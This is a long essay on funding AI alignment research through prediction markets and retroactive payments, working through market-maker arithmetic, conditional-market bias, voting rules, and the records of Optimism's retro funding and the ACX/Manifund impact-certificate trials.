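Hanson's own examples are the two 100-year rows, which he rounds to $20,000 and $339,000. Over ten years, a more useful wait for alignment research, interest adds very little. A funder who wanted a careful verdict by then would have to pay for most of it herself.

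A historian with a large budget could still be careless or biased. Hanson would appoint several teams that work independently, unaware of each other, and use the median of their rankings. He would also have later historians judge the first ones after another 30 years. If each historian had about a one in three chance of facing such a review, with money and reputation at stake, she would have reason to give a verdict that her successors would share. Markets could also forecast those reviews, and the forecasts could help decide which historians get the work.

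To test whether historians can evaluate past research, Hanson proposes first paying separate teams to rank work from 30 to 300 years ago and seeing how much they agree. In *Reforming Academic Incentives*, he estimates that this kind of expert analysis might take six professors six years and cost $5 million. A further $100 million would then go to choosing ten people based on the markets. He describes the plan as "more worth trying than known to work".

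### Why would academics care about the price?

In *More Academic Prestige Futures*, Hanson argues that a university would be embarrassed to ignore a market price that ranked its star professor below an unknown. Academics defend their judgements of one another as the best available guide to who advances knowledge. If they disagree with the market, they can buy the contracts they think it undervalues and expect to profit. People could ask why a department that keeps rejecting the market's estimates never bets against them.

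He would apply this pressure gradually. The first markets would cover a few fields and settle fairly soon, with enough subsidy to attract informed traders. If their prices proved accurate, people might take longer-term markets seriously.

Authors would be tempted to buy contracts on their own work to raise the price. Hanson expects other traders to anticipate this and sell to them, so vain authors would subsidise the market. This works if other traders can tell whether an author is buying out of vanity or knowledge. An author who buys heavily may know that her latest experiment has succeeded, and a trader who sells to her unaware of this will lose money.

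Authors could also change the work itself. A reader of the same post warned that scientists would learn which features raised a study's price and manipulate their data to produce them. One reply was that scientists already do this to get published, so the market is an improvement as long as it does not make the problem worse. That is a reasonable answer for psychology or biology. But an alignment researcher who learned that traders reward high scores on a familiar benchmark could tune her method to it, and the tests that would reveal this might be ten years away.

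### Who pays for the forecast?

Traders will not spend time studying a paper unless they can expect to profit, and in an unsubsidised market one trader's gain is another's loss. Chen and Pennock (2010) explain in *Designing Markets for Prediction* that if everyone is rational and trades only for profit, nobody trades, because anyone willing to take the other side of a bet must know something they don't. A subsidy solves this by letting informed traders win money from the market's sponsor.

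A sponsor could add money to the pot, as Alexander suggested in a fictional account of science run by betting. Hanson objected that everyone with money in the pot would share the subsidy, including people who had learned nothing about the question. He would instead give the subsidy to an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell at a price set by a formula. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) supplied the formula that had become standard by 2010.

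Suppose a panel will decide whether a method worked, so there are two outcomes and a contract on each. A contract pays $1 if its outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. Let q₁ and q₂ be the numbers of contracts that traders hold on each outcome. The program keeps track of the total that traders have paid with a cost function:

C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

With more outcomes, the bracket has one term for each, so the general form is C(q) = b ln(Σ e^(q_i/b)). A trader who buys contracts pays the difference between C after her purchase and C before it. The current price of a contract on the first outcome is its share of the bracket:

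p₁ = e^(q₁/b) ÷ (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

The prices of the two contracts always add up to $1, so the program can read them as probabilities. Buying one contract raises its price and lowers the other's. The sponsor chooses b, which determines how much money it takes to move the prices.

Let b be $1,000, and let the market open with no contracts sold, so both prices are 50 cents. A trader who has studied the method thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of success. To move the price to 70 cents, she has to buy about 847 contracts (1,000 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3)). They cost her about $511, or 60 cents each on average, since the price rises as she buys. If the panel decides that the method worked, she receives $847, a profit of $336. Otherwise, she loses her $511. By her own estimate, her expected profit is about $82.

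The trader has no reason to exaggerate the chance. If she believed it was 60 per cent, she could stop buying when the price reached 60 cents and expect to make about $20. If she pushed the price to 70 cents, the last contracts would cost more than she thought they were worth, and she would expect to lose about $2 overall.

The sponsor's loss depends only on where the price starts and where it ends. If a second trader moves the price from 70 to 90 cents and the method succeeds, she makes $251. The sponsor has then lost $588 to the two traders, the same amount one trader would have won by moving the price from 50 to 90 cents. A hundred traders could push the price back and forth in between without adding to the sponsor's loss. The most the sponsor can lose is $1,000 × ln 2, or $693, which happens if traders become certain of the right answer.

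That limit applies when the market opens at 50 per cent. A sponsor who thinks most methods fail might open it at 10 per cent. If she is right about the odds, her expected loss is at most about $325. But if this method succeeds, she could lose up to $2,303.

A small subsidy also buys little careful work. Few people would spend a week examining an alignment paper for an expected profit of $82. To raise that profit to $5,000, the sponsor would have to set b at about $61,000 and risk about $42,000 on a single paper. In *Shoulda-Listened Futures*, half of a $20 fee goes to the market. If the sponsor can lose at most $10, b is about $14, and a trader who moves the price from 50 to 70 cents expects to make $1.19. Hanson's scheme would therefore rely heavily on authors who overrate their own work and lose money to better-informed traders.

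The same program can forecast a paper's rank. One contract could pay 80 cents if historians placed the paper above 80 per cent of its contemporaries, and the opposite contract would pay the remaining 20 cents. Traders would push the price towards the rank they expected, and the sponsor's maximum loss would be no higher than before.

Under the formula, someone who trades only once does best by betting honestly. Chen and Pennock point out that a repeat trader may do better by bluffing. An expert who knows that a method works could first bet against it, let others follow her, and then buy contracts on its success cheaply. She loses money if nobody follows, so bluffing is more tempting in a market with one recognised expert and many imitators, and some alignment topics have only a handful of specialists.

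### Judging only a sample

Hanson's 1990 paper describes a way to avoid judging everything. He imagines a market holding only $10, a judge who charges $5 and a rule that at most a tenth of the money can be spent on judging. The organisers gamble the $10 on a one in five chance of $50. If they win, they can pay the judge, because $5 is a tenth of $50. If they lose, every contract becomes worthless and no judging is needed. The gamble leaves traders no worse off on average, because a win multiplies the value of their contracts by five before the judge takes his fee.

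Later designs draw some works at random and refund the bets on the rest. Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting systems, developed a general form of this called prediction-augmented evaluation. In his example, a trusted reviewer scores research papers from 1 to 10 but cannot read them all. Forecasters have a month to predict her scores for 100 papers, and she then reviews ten drawn at random. If she would otherwise spend four hours on each of the 100, she can spend 40 hours on each of the ten. Readers can use the forecasts for the other 90 and check how reliable they are by comparing forecasts with scores for the ten she reviewed.

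The draw has to be unpredictable and come after the forecasts, or people would study only the papers the reviewer was going to read. Gooen also considered letting the reviewer choose papers whose forecasts looked doubtful. She would then spend her time on likely mistakes, but forecasters might concentrate on the papers they expected her to choose. A compromise is to give important papers a higher chance of selection and announce the chances in advance.

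Evaluating a random sample of papers saves money on judges but not on forecasters. Suppose there are 100 papers, and each would cost $20,000 to evaluate. Evaluating one instead of all of them cuts the cost of judging from $2 million to $20,000. But a trader who expected to make $82 on a paper now has a 1 per cent chance that her bet will count, so her expected profit falls to 82 cents. To restore it, the sponsor must make the stakes 100 times as large by setting b at $100,000. The sponsor may then lose up to $69,315 on the one market that counts, the same as the maximum total loss on 100 smaller markets at $693 each.

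Traders don't necessarily need 100 times as much capital for the larger stakes. If the organisers will draw exactly one paper, a bank can exchange a deposit of $51,083 for 100 claims to that sum, one for each paper and valid only if the organisers draw that paper. A trader can then use the same deposit to bet on all 100 papers. Someone who understands only one paper must still commit the full sum for a 1 per cent chance that the bet will count.

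*Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* considers how an organiser should divide a budget between the two groups. In its example, a trusted judge will say in ten years how much a policy has added to a country's income. Its author suspects that organisers can spend less on evaluators. In a programme with 60 projects, such as AISI's, a 1 per cent sample would usually contain none. A 10 per cent sample would contain six, and evaluating them at $20,000 each would cost $120,000.

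Buterin's Deep Funding, which he launched in late 2024, uses sampling to allocate money for open-source software. It represents Ethereum's software as a network of projects that depend on one another, and is meant to estimate how much of the credit for each project belongs to the projects it relies on. There are too many links for people to assess them all, so competitors submit AI models or other programs that propose a share for every link. Human jurors examine a sample, for example by saying which of two components contributed more to a project and by how much. The scheme then favours the programs whose proposals best match the jurors' answers. Competitors do not know which links the jurors will examine, so the surest way to win is to predict the jurors' judgement across the whole network.

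These jurors judge software that people already use, and they give their answers now. A version for alignment could ask AI models to predict what a panel would conclude in ten years, but nobody could tell which models were predicting well until the panel reached its verdict.

### Markets that depend on the grant

A funder wants to know what will happen if she pays for a project, and whether it would happen anyway. A conditional market appears to answer both questions. Traders use one set of contracts to forecast the project's success if it receives a grant, and another to forecast its success if it does not. Once the funder has decided, the market refunds all trades in the set whose condition was not met, and the other set remains in force.

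*using betting markets to make decisions* illustrates the method with chess. Before each turn, people bet on which move is most likely to lead to a win. The player makes the move with the best odds, and everyone who bet on another move gets their money back. Hanson suggests that journals could similarly use such markets to forecast how historians would rank each submission if the journal published it, and accept those with the highest forecasts.

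Such prices can mislead a funder. Suppose that half of all applicants are strong teams, which succeed 80 per cent of the time, and half are weak teams, which succeed 10 per cent of the time, whether or not they get a grant. Traders cannot tell which kind a team is, but they know that the committee will find out in an interview and will fund all the strong teams and none of the weak ones. A grant would therefore show that the team is strong, and a rejection that it is weak, so traders price success at 80 per cent with a grant and 10 per cent without one. Both prices are correct, but a funder who took the difference of 70 percentage points as the effect of the grant would be wrong, because the grant has no effect.

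This problem is central to a recent dispute over futarchy, Hanson's proposal that governments and other organisations should adopt the policies that conditional markets predict will have better results. In 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued that the flaw is fundamental, because the markets measure what a decision reveals as well as what it causes. Defenders reply that the bias arises only when decision-makers know something that traders do not. If the committee published its interview notes before trading closed, traders would know whether the team was strong. They would then put its chance at 80 per cent with or without the grant, and the gap would disappear.

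That reply is sound if disclosure is complete. A grant committee often cannot disclose everything, because referees write in confidence and interviewers don't record all their impressions. Even if the remaining bias is small, it could matter, because the effect the funder wants to measure may also be small.

Random selection removes the bias even when the committee doesn't share what it knows. If a coin flip decides whether the team gets the grant, traders learn nothing about the team from the decision. Both prices in the example are then 45 per cent, the average for strong and weak teams, and the funder can see that the grant has no effect.

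The funder does not have to decide every case by lot, but the market must count only the cases decided that way. Suppose the committee decides 90 per cent of applications itself and tosses a coin for the rest. If bets stand in every case, a grant is still strong evidence of quality, and the prices are 76.5 per cent with a grant and 13.5 per cent without one, a gap of 63 points. If the market refunds all bets unless the coin made the decision, both prices return to 45 per cent.

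Out of 100 applications, a coin flip would then decide ten. On average, the flip would reverse the committee's decision in five of them, funding weak teams or rejecting strong ones. The funder must also keep her promise to follow the flip, even when that means rejecting a team she badly wants to support. Because 90 per cent of traders' bets would be cancelled, she would have to raise the stakes tenfold to keep their incentive the same.

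A second problem arises when a funder uses the market to make a decision. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that she can check forecasts only for the option she chooses, because the others never happen. An expert may therefore gain by steering her towards the option on which he can win the most money.

Suppose a funder will support whichever of two projects has the higher forecast, and each market uses the formula above with b at $1,000. Project A is correctly priced at 80 per cent. Project B is priced at 50 per cent, but a trader knows that its true chance is 75 per cent. If she only raises B to 75 per cent, the funder still chooses A, the market refunds her bets on B, and she earns nothing. If she also pushes A down to 74 per cent just before trading closes, the funder chooses B, the worse project. She then expects to make about $131 on B, and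 her false bet against A costs her nothing because the market refunds it.

*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a general result by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who showed that in certain decision markets a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing a worse option to win. The paper concludes that using such markets to make real decisions "generally appears to be a hard problem".

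Chen, Kash and colleagues solve this by having the decision-maker give every option some chance of being chosen, and scale up traders' gains and losses when an unlikely option is chosen. In the example, the funder could choose the project with the higher forecast 95 per cent of the time and the other project 5 per cent of the time. The funder would then divide each gain or loss by the chosen project's probability of being chosen, so results on the less likely project would count 20 times. The trader now expects to make $131 from her honest bet on B, whichever project has the higher forecast. Her false bet against A would lose about $10 on average, so she has no reason to place it.

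This honesty has two drawbacks for the funder. One time in 20, she has to support the project that looks worse. When that happens, she may owe traders as much as $13,863 (20 times $693) if that project's market opened at 50 per cent. If she reduces the chance of choosing the worse-looking project to 1 per cent, the most she could owe rises to $69,315. Traders' possible losses grow in the same proportion, and the market has to collect enough from them in advance to cover those losses.

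A funder who trusts one expert can avoid the lottery. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), Chen, Kash and colleagues compare asking experts to forecast every option with asking a single expert to recommend one. If the funder pays the expert a small share of the chosen project's eventual value, she does best by recommending the project she expects to be worth most. But the funder doesn't learn how the other projects compare, and can't combine the knowledge of several experts who disagree.

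Optimism tried conditional markets on real grants in 2025. Forecasters used play money to predict how much each candidate project, if it received a grant, would increase the value of assets deposited on Optimism's family of networks. The forecasts covered about three months. The markets were to choose five projects to receive 100,000 of Optimism's own tokens each, and the organisation's grants council chose separately for comparison.

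A forecast of how much a project will grow if it receives a grant does not show how much of that growth the grant would cause. Suppose one project would attract $50 million with or without the grant, while another would attract $12 million with it and $2 million without. A contest that rewards the highest forecast would select the first project, where the grant adds nothing, over the second, where it would add $10 million. The organisers could have run a second market on each project's growth without a grant, but they would have needed a lottery to make the two prices comparable.

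An alignment funder could limit what it gives up by using such a lottery only for borderline applications. A programme the size of AISI's could fund its 50 favourites outright and choose the other ten of its 60 projects by lottery from the 20 next-ranked applications. Its reviewers would probably have struggled to rank those 20 anyway, so choosing among them at random would do little harm. The market would then show how much difference a grant makes to borderline projects, which the funder needs to know when deciding whether to expand the programme. It would not show whether the 50 favourites needed the money.

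## What happened when funders paid after the fact?

Funders have tried retroactive payment several times since 2015, mostly with small sums. In some trials, they paid for work that had been finished before the people doing it knew anyone might pay. In others, investors put up money beforehand and waited for the work to be evaluated, so they had to decide whether the expected payment justified the cost.

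| Trial | Money | Judges | From work to verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact Purchase, 2015 | $10,000 planned | The two organisers | Up to about two years | Bought shares in two of eight projects in its first round |
| Optimism round 1, 2021 | $1 million | About two dozen | No fixed wait | 58 projects received money |
| Optimism round 2, 2023 | 10 million OP tokens | 69 | No fixed wait | All 195 projects received money |
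| ACX mini-grants, 2023 | About $31,000 | Five | About six months | 3 of 18 projects made a profit for investors |
| Manifold Community Fund, 2023–24 | $16,000 | Mainly Manifold staff | One to three months | 12 projects received money |
| ACX certificates, 2024 | About $50,000 from investors | Five funds | About a year, as planned | 12 projects went ahead; later payment unclear |

### The Impact Purchase

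In early 2015, a few months after Christiano proposed certificates of impact, he and Katja Grace began buying some. In *usd10k of experimental ea funding*, they invited people to sell the credit for useful things they had already done. The sellers came mostly from effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the most cost-effective ways to help others.

The Impact Purchase's *Impact purchase first round results* (2015) lists eight submissions, including research, teaching, mentoring and a $100 donation to charity. Christiano and Grace paid $600 for half of Ben Kuhn's blog post on whether donation matching works. Kuhn told his readers that they should now think of the post as only half as good a deed as before. Christiano and Grace also paid $400 for 3 per cent of Oliver Habryka's work organising parties to mark the end of a long online novel.

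To value the post, the organisers guessed that groups in the movement raised about $500,000 a year through donation matching, and that a full understanding of the subject would add $6,000 a year. They thought the post supplied a thirtieth of that understanding and would stay useful for three years. Multiplying $6,000 by three and dividing by 30 gave $600 of extra donations. For the parties, they multiplied 1,300 guests by $15 and gave Habryka a quarter of the credit, which came to about $5,000. They used these figures only to compare projects, so an error that affected every project equally would not matter.

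They did not try to value three of the submissions. One was for mentoring, which seemed too hard to assess, and in the other two they could not easily separate the seller's contribution from other people's. Even the rough estimates they made took a lot of time relative to the budget of about $1,000 a round. They expected the work to become easier with practice, just as shoppers can choose between bottles of ketchup without working out the value of ketchup from first principles.

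In a later purchase, informed buyers priced the same work very differently. *impact purchase round 2* valued the founding of an effective altruism group in Melbourne at $70,000 of extra donations. In the following round, the organisers paid $1,700 for another seventieth of the credit, which implied $119,000 for the whole. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another buyer, paid $200 for 0.4 per cent, which implied $50,000. The founders had done the work in 2013, so the buyers had about two years of hindsight, but they still could not know how much the members would have donated if nobody had founded the group.

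By December the organisers had spent only half of the $10,000. The earlier rounds had used an auction designed so that sellers did best by asking an honest price. According to *final round of the impact purchase* (2015), this made the process much more burdensome for both sides, and the incentives could never be very good once there were several buyers. For the last round, sellers only had to send one sentence and a price, and the organisers were willing to haggle.

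The first sellers had finished their work before the announcement, so their sales cannot show whether the prospect of payment changes what people choose to do.

### Optimism's judges

Optimism used far more money and many more judges, whom it called badgeholders. Of the 76 projects in the first round, 58 received votes. For the second round, Optimism chose 71 badgeholders and gave them two weeks in March 2023 to divide 10 million of its OP tokens among 195 projects.

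Optimism's *RetroPGF2* (2023) reports that badgeholders' most common complaint was having far too many projects to review. The median badgeholder supported 30 projects. If that was also the average, each project received votes from only ten or eleven of the 69 badgeholders who voted. Every project still received something, because each badgeholder controlled about 145,000 tokens and could make a substantial award with a small share of them.

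Very valuable projects received little more than moderately useful ones. If investors had funded the work, they would have done better to back safe projects, because a fund that pays about the same for every success doesn't compensate investors for the failures among risky projects.

Many recipients were surprised to get anything. Optimism took this as a sign that people were not yet investing in useful work in the hope of a later reward.

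Badgeholders also had trouble judging from the applications what projects had already achieved. Applicants often described what they hoped to achieve, and listed their other sources of money without amounts. Some badgeholders discussed whether to count future benefits. In an informal Twitter poll by Tim Beiko, a majority of respondents thought a retroactive fund should give some weight to value that a project had not yet delivered. Judges would then have to make the predictions that Buterin had wanted to avoid.

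Even an occasional retroactive payment can affect behaviour, as a dispute over one award shows. Optimism tried to reward individual contributors to EIP-4844, a planned upgrade to Ethereum, and listed contributors with a share for each. Some Ethereum developers objected. One asked whether he should now choose tasks that interested Optimism in the hope of a larger payment. Another thought such awards encouraged people to do visible and popular work. Although Optimism's own engineers had been closely involved in the upgrade, the list left out some deserving people. The largest award of the round went to Protocol Guild, a group of Ethereum developers that avoids this problem by not assessing the quality of each member's contribution.

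Optimism's third round offered 30 million tokens, worth about $53 million at the time. Blockworks' *Optimism squabbles over public goods funding to VC-backed projects* describes an argument over whether companies with venture capital should receive any of it. A company's other income is irrelevant if the aim is to reward usefulness, but if the aim is to support work that would not otherwise exist, funding a company that already has money may achieve very little. Optimism's principle that profit should equal impact did not settle which aim Optimism had.

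### How should judges' votes become payments?

Optimism changed its voting rule repeatedly. Suppose three judges are dividing a budget among projects A, B and C. The first wants to split it 50, 20 and 30 per cent, the second 70, 20 and 10, and the third 40, 40 and 20. Both the result and the benefit of voting dishonestly depend on the rule. The last column below shows what A would receive if the second judge voted to give it the whole budget.

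| Rule | A | B | C | A, if that judge exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (round 1) | 43.4% | 30.5% | 26.1% | 53.0% |
| Mean (round 2) | 53.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 63.3% |
| Median, scaled to fit the budget (round 4, without its limits) | 55.6% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 55.6% |
| Majoritarian phantoms (proposed) | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

Under quadratic voting, a judge's influence on a project is the square root of the tokens she gives it, so doubling her influence takes four times as many tokens. The mean rule averages the votes. Under either of these rules, a judge can move the result towards her real preference by exaggerating. The median rule takes the middle vote for each project, so one extreme vote matters less. In the example, the middle votes add up to only 90 per cent, so the rule increases them all in proportion.

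*A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) checked these rules against seven properties, including that no judge can get a result closer to her wishes by misreporting them and that voting never leaves a judge worse off than abstaining. The mean rule from round 2 had five of the properties. The round 3 rule, which used medians and required a minimum level of support, had none, and the capped version in round 4 had one. The later rules therefore did worse on this list, although medians do protect against a single extreme vote.

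They recommend majoritarian phantoms, a method that adds imaginary votes to the real ones. With three judges, it adds four imaginary votes, which start as two for the whole budget and two for nothing. These cancel out, so the median of all seven votes is the median of the real ones. If the medians add up to less than the budget, as they do here, the method raises one of the zero votes for every project at once until the medians add up to the budget. Here that vote stops at 25 per cent, which lifts B and C from 20 to 25 per cent and leaves A at 50. If the medians add up to more than the budget, the method lowers one of the votes for the whole budget instead. When there are more than two projects, no judge can gain by exaggerating.

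The proposed rule has six of the seven properties. It lacks proportionality, which would guarantee a matching share of the money to a minority of judges who all support the same project. In simulations based on round 4, in which 108 judges divided 8 million tokens among 229 projects, the rule was harder to manipulate by bribing judges than the earlier rules were. Briman and colleagues acknowledge that its advantage over the median rules was often modest. The differences in fairness and in how closely the awards matched the correct ones were typically small and not statistically significant.

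Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025) make a different recommendation in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*. They point out that a median can be vulnerable to very small votes if the rule ignores judges who gave nothing, as it did in round 3. Suppose three judges give a project 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 tokens, so its median is 30,000. If two opponents each give it one token instead of nothing, their votes count and the median falls by two-thirds, to 10,000.

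Yu and colleagues prefer quadratic voting, though judges can gain by trading support. A judge who puts 100 tokens on her favourite project has an influence of ten, the square root of 100. If she and a colleague each put 50 tokens on both their favourites, each project gets about 14, so both judges gain about 41 per cent. Yu and colleagues suggest changing the judges regularly, because people who don't expect to vote together again have less reason to keep such a bargain. But changing judges loses experience, which matters most in fields with few qualified judges, such as alignment.

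Yu and colleagues also simulated conspiracies with 133 judges and 374 projects. On their measure of distortion, organised supporters of several projects scored about 0.25 under quadratic voting and more than 9,000 under the mean and median rules. The gap is less informative than it looks, because the scores do not compare conspiracies of the same size. On their formula, a score of about 9,200 corresponds to nearly the whole budget going to four projects. Under the mean rule, conspirators can redirect only their own tokens, so almost every judge would have to take part to produce that result, whereas the quadratic simulation, as they describe it, keeps the honest judges' votes.

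Neither paper could test whether the judges had recognised valuable work. In their simulations, Briman and colleagues invented the correct awards and had the computer generate all the votes from them. A rule that prevents cheating does not help honest judges who have ten minutes for each project and know little about it.

### From votes to metrics, and then a pause

Optimism tried to reduce the workload of its citizen judges by having them vote on evaluation algorithms instead of projects. *Retro Funding S7*, by cerv1.eth, a contributor from the analysis group Open Source Observer, describes how this worked that season. A program can apply the chosen algorithm to hundreds of projects, so no citizen has to read hundreds of funding applications. The round aimed to reward apps on Optimism's networks that people used, that attracted deposits and that worked across several networks.

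This approach suits software whose use leaves a public record, but it is much less suitable for a safety method whose main benefit is preventing accidents. Developers who know the formula also have a reason to increase the numbers it uses, whether or not users benefit.

The payments stopped after that season. Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* lists retroactive funding as "Program Paused", and the programme had not resumed by 2026. Optimism's *season 9 from experiment to organization* says the organisation learned a lot from the programme but needs to reconsider its place now that business customers are the priority. Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* says that letting the community allocate money no longer fits the business or governance strategy.

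Optimism changed its priorities and did not say that judging past work had failed, but the reason makes little difference to anyone who had invested in expectation of another round. According to Briman and colleagues, the first four rounds had distributed more than $100 million, and Optimism had earmarked another $1.3 billion for later ones. An investor who saw those figures in 2024 could reasonably have expected the rounds to continue. The programme made its first awards in October 2021, so a project that began then with a ten-year wait would be due for payment in 2031. The investor's chance of being paid, p, therefore depends partly on whether the funder is still making awards by then, and not only on the research.

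### Investors with six months to wait

The 2023 mini-grants tested the whole sequence, from a founder's proposal to an investor's profit or loss. Scott Alexander and Manifold Markets, a prediction site that uses play money, promised at least $20,000 for successful projects related to forecasting. Investors spent $33,220 on 18 projects. About six months later, five judges, including Alexander, valued each project, and the organisers used the median as the price.

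On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reported that only one project would have made money at those prices. He and Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold who also ran Manifund, then decided to pay more than the median for two others they especially liked. This raised the total judged value of the 18 projects from $21,125 to $31,125 and the number of profitable ones to three. Alexander put the comparable success rate in ordinary venture capital at 35 per cent, about twice the rate for these projects.

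Some of the money went to founders who had kept shares. On the two projects for which the organisers raised the price, founders were due $4,324. Investors therefore got back at most about 81 cents per dollar, and would have got back less if the organisers had kept to the median. If investors had required a 10 per cent return over ten years, the same projects would have had to earn them more than $86,000.

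The judges might also have valued the projects more highly if they had waited longer. The most profitable project was a course on rationality and effective altruism that Max Morawski taught at the University of Maryland. An investor bought all of it for $300. Morawski expected about ten students and got 60, and the judges valued the course at $7,500. Alexander also estimated what it might be worth over a longer period. If Morawski taught for three years and 5 per cent of his students became committed to effective altruism, that would be nine people, perhaps four of whom would not have joined without the course. If one of those four gave away a tenth of her income for life and another went into useful work, the course might be worth $100,000.

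Alexander did not fully trust that figure, because such assumptions make education look better than almost anything else. The judges had to make some assumptions, though. Six months after the work began, they knew how many students had come, but their verdict still depended partly on predicting what those students would do with their lives.

This caused more trouble with a project by Devansh Mehta, who was building an impact market for social programmes and investigative journalism in India. Marcus Abramovitch, a judge who was also Manifold's top-ranked forecaster, recommended $50,000. He thought the project had achieved less than a tenth of what it could and might eventually be worth millions. The other judges were confused by the project or doubted it would work, and the median recommendation was $1,000.

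Alexander felt that they had failed Mehta and the idea of impact markets. The market was meant to reward good work without anyone having to predict it, but the project was unfinished, so the judges had to predict how it would turn out. He offered Mehta and his main investor a choice. They could take the $1,000 immediately, or keep their certificates until the project ended and then receive whatever Alexander thought it was worth, up to $10,000. If it failed, they would get nothing. Even ignoring the delay, waiting was worthwhile only if they expected an average payment of more than $1,000, which would require, for example, a better than 10 per cent chance of the full $10,000.

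A different way of combining the judges' figures would not have solved the problem. The mean would have put the price at more than $10,000, nearly all of it because of Abramovitch. Using the median protects the funder from one judge who is wildly wrong, but it also discounts the figure of one who has understood something the others missed. After six months, nobody could tell which kind of judge Abramovitch was. Funders of alignment research would make a comparable mistake if they set the date of the verdict before anyone had built the systems on which the method must work.

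The investors had also backed work the judges did not particularly want. Their largest purchase, at $8,000, was a subsidy for betting on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. The judges could not see what this added to the many markets already there. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news site built around forecasts, because its founder, Marcel, valued it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the organisers later thought it was worth $6,000. Alexander noted that Marcel might have asked for his costs in an ordinary grants round and received them.

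Chen also had a conflict of interest. He was an investor, a judge and a funder of Manifolio, an app that helps people bet on Manifold, and as an owner of Manifold he stood to benefit from the app. Alexander accepted this in a small test where Chen was giving away more than he could gain. Buterin had warned about judges who own a stake in what they judge, and in this trial the pool of informed people was small enough for such a conflict to arise by accident.

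Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. It had finished without anyone complaining of being cheated, but he disagreed with many of the investors' choices and thought a market with one buyer, one sale date and a small fixed budget was in many ways fake. In its review of 2023, Manifund gave the trial 7 out of 10, mainly because the system had worked at all.

### More frequent verdicts

In the Manifold Community Fund, which supported projects for users of Manifold, judges made offers once a month for three months so that investors and founders would not have to wait six months to learn how they were doing. Manifund found the judges' comments useful but the offers almost irrelevant, because nobody sold until the final round. Each offer covered only the work done so far, while a certificate also carried a claim to later work, so owners expected a higher price at the end.

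The judges also got tired, with fewer of Manifold's staff taking part each month and the last verdicts coming a month late. Manifund had added an automated market maker so that investors could trade between verdicts, but they could not bet against a project unless they already owned part of it, so prices stayed too high. The best projects received no money from investors, and Manifund concluded that an ordinary prize would have worked as well.

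Essay contests were an even worse fit. In 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, offered $225,000 in prizes for essays about the future of AI. Manifund invited entrants to sell shares in their possible winnings. Only five essays were offered this way, none won, and Manifund rated the attempt 2 out of 10. It tried again as an official partner of a contest with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, but no investors came. Essayists have usually finished writing before anyone can invest, so selling shares can protect them against not winning but can't fund the writing.

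### Five funders who might pay

The ACX certificate market of 2024 came closer to what alignment research would need. Alexander first gave $1.35 million in ordinary grants to 33 projects, and rejected applicants could look for investors. Five funders agreed to consider buying successful projects in 2025. Two of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, support work on AI risk. The others were the next ACX Grants round, an animal welfare fund and a fund that supports the effective altruism movement.

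The funders agreed to judge each finished project as if it were a new grant application that was certain to succeed. They set aside no fixed sum for this, so each project would compete with ordinary applicants for the $5 million to $33 million that the funders spent each year. This pool was much larger than the one in the mini-grants, but payouts were harder to estimate because an investor had to guess which funders would be interested, how strong their other applicants would be and how much the funders would pay.

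Investors gave 12 projects the minimum they needed, about $50,000 in total, at a combined valuation of about $200,000. When few investors appeared, Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest, and the donor behind the scheme, Anton Makiievskyi, added $5,000 for one volunteer who had written especially thoughtful comments. The volunteers helped allocate about $17,000, a third of the total if it all went to projects that reached their minimum. They did careful work, and most enjoyed it. But because they were investing a donor's money, their choices don't show what return they would demand on their own money.

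Manifund thought the earlier grants had made the market harder for investors because Alexander had already funded most of the obviously good projects, leaving them to choose among the doubtful ones. Well-informed investors can add the most value by judging doubtful projects. But the market had no common theme, and investors found it difficult to compare projects in fields from biotechnology to AI alignment.

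The five funders were supposed to pay in 2025, but it is unclear whether they did. That autumn, in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025*, Alexander wrote that he hadn't "gotten to the impact certificates yet" and would announce them once they happened. He may have meant payments for the 2024 projects or a new set of certificates. Chen's 2026 retrospective, *What happened to impact markets?*, mentions no payments from the round. When a reader suggested paying generously for large amounts of past work, Chen replied that Manifund had not historically done "really large retro funding".

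Even if the funders paid, investors had to wait longer than planned for any public news of it. After a few late payments, investors would expect delays and finance fewer projects at the same promised price.

### Who will promise to pay?

Manifund's review of 2023 reported that retro funders were the hardest participants to recruit, since most donors think of their money as making future work possible and have to be persuaded to spend it on work that already exists. Donors can reasonably object that paying now cannot change work that is already done. It can only strengthen the belief that good work will earn money later. Every funder in the field benefits from that belief, though the donor who keeps the promise bears the whole cost.

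The collapse of the crypto exchange FTX in November 2022 made such promises harder to trust. About seven months earlier, FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had approved $500,000 for Manifund's parent organisation. Manifund says the collapse severely disrupted funding in effective altruism and led to long waits for grant decisions. Researchers the Future Fund had already paid had at least been able to do some work. If the fund had instead promised to buy successful research in 2025, researchers and their investors would have received nothing, even for good results.

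A rich funder can therefore fail within a year, and a solvent one can change its strategy, as Optimism did. Two cases are too few to show how often retro funders disappear, but even a modest yearly risk adds up over a long wait. If a funder has a 10 per cent chance each year of failing or changing its mind, the chance that it will still pay is 90 per cent after one year and about 35 per cent after ten. An investor who would have accepted a promise of $1 million in ten years from a reliable funder would need a promise of about $2.9 million from this one.

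Chen still considers impact markets the best method known for coordinating charity on a large scale, but his own evidence of demand is discouraging. Nobody signed up when he proposed a session on their future at a conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander. In his account, Manifund's plan to prove the idea with small trials failed because few people can judge an early project well, and because the overhead of coordinating everyone is too high when the sums are small. A judge may need a day to assess a project whether it cost $3,000 or $3 million. For the $3,000 project, that day's work may cost more than a better decision could save.

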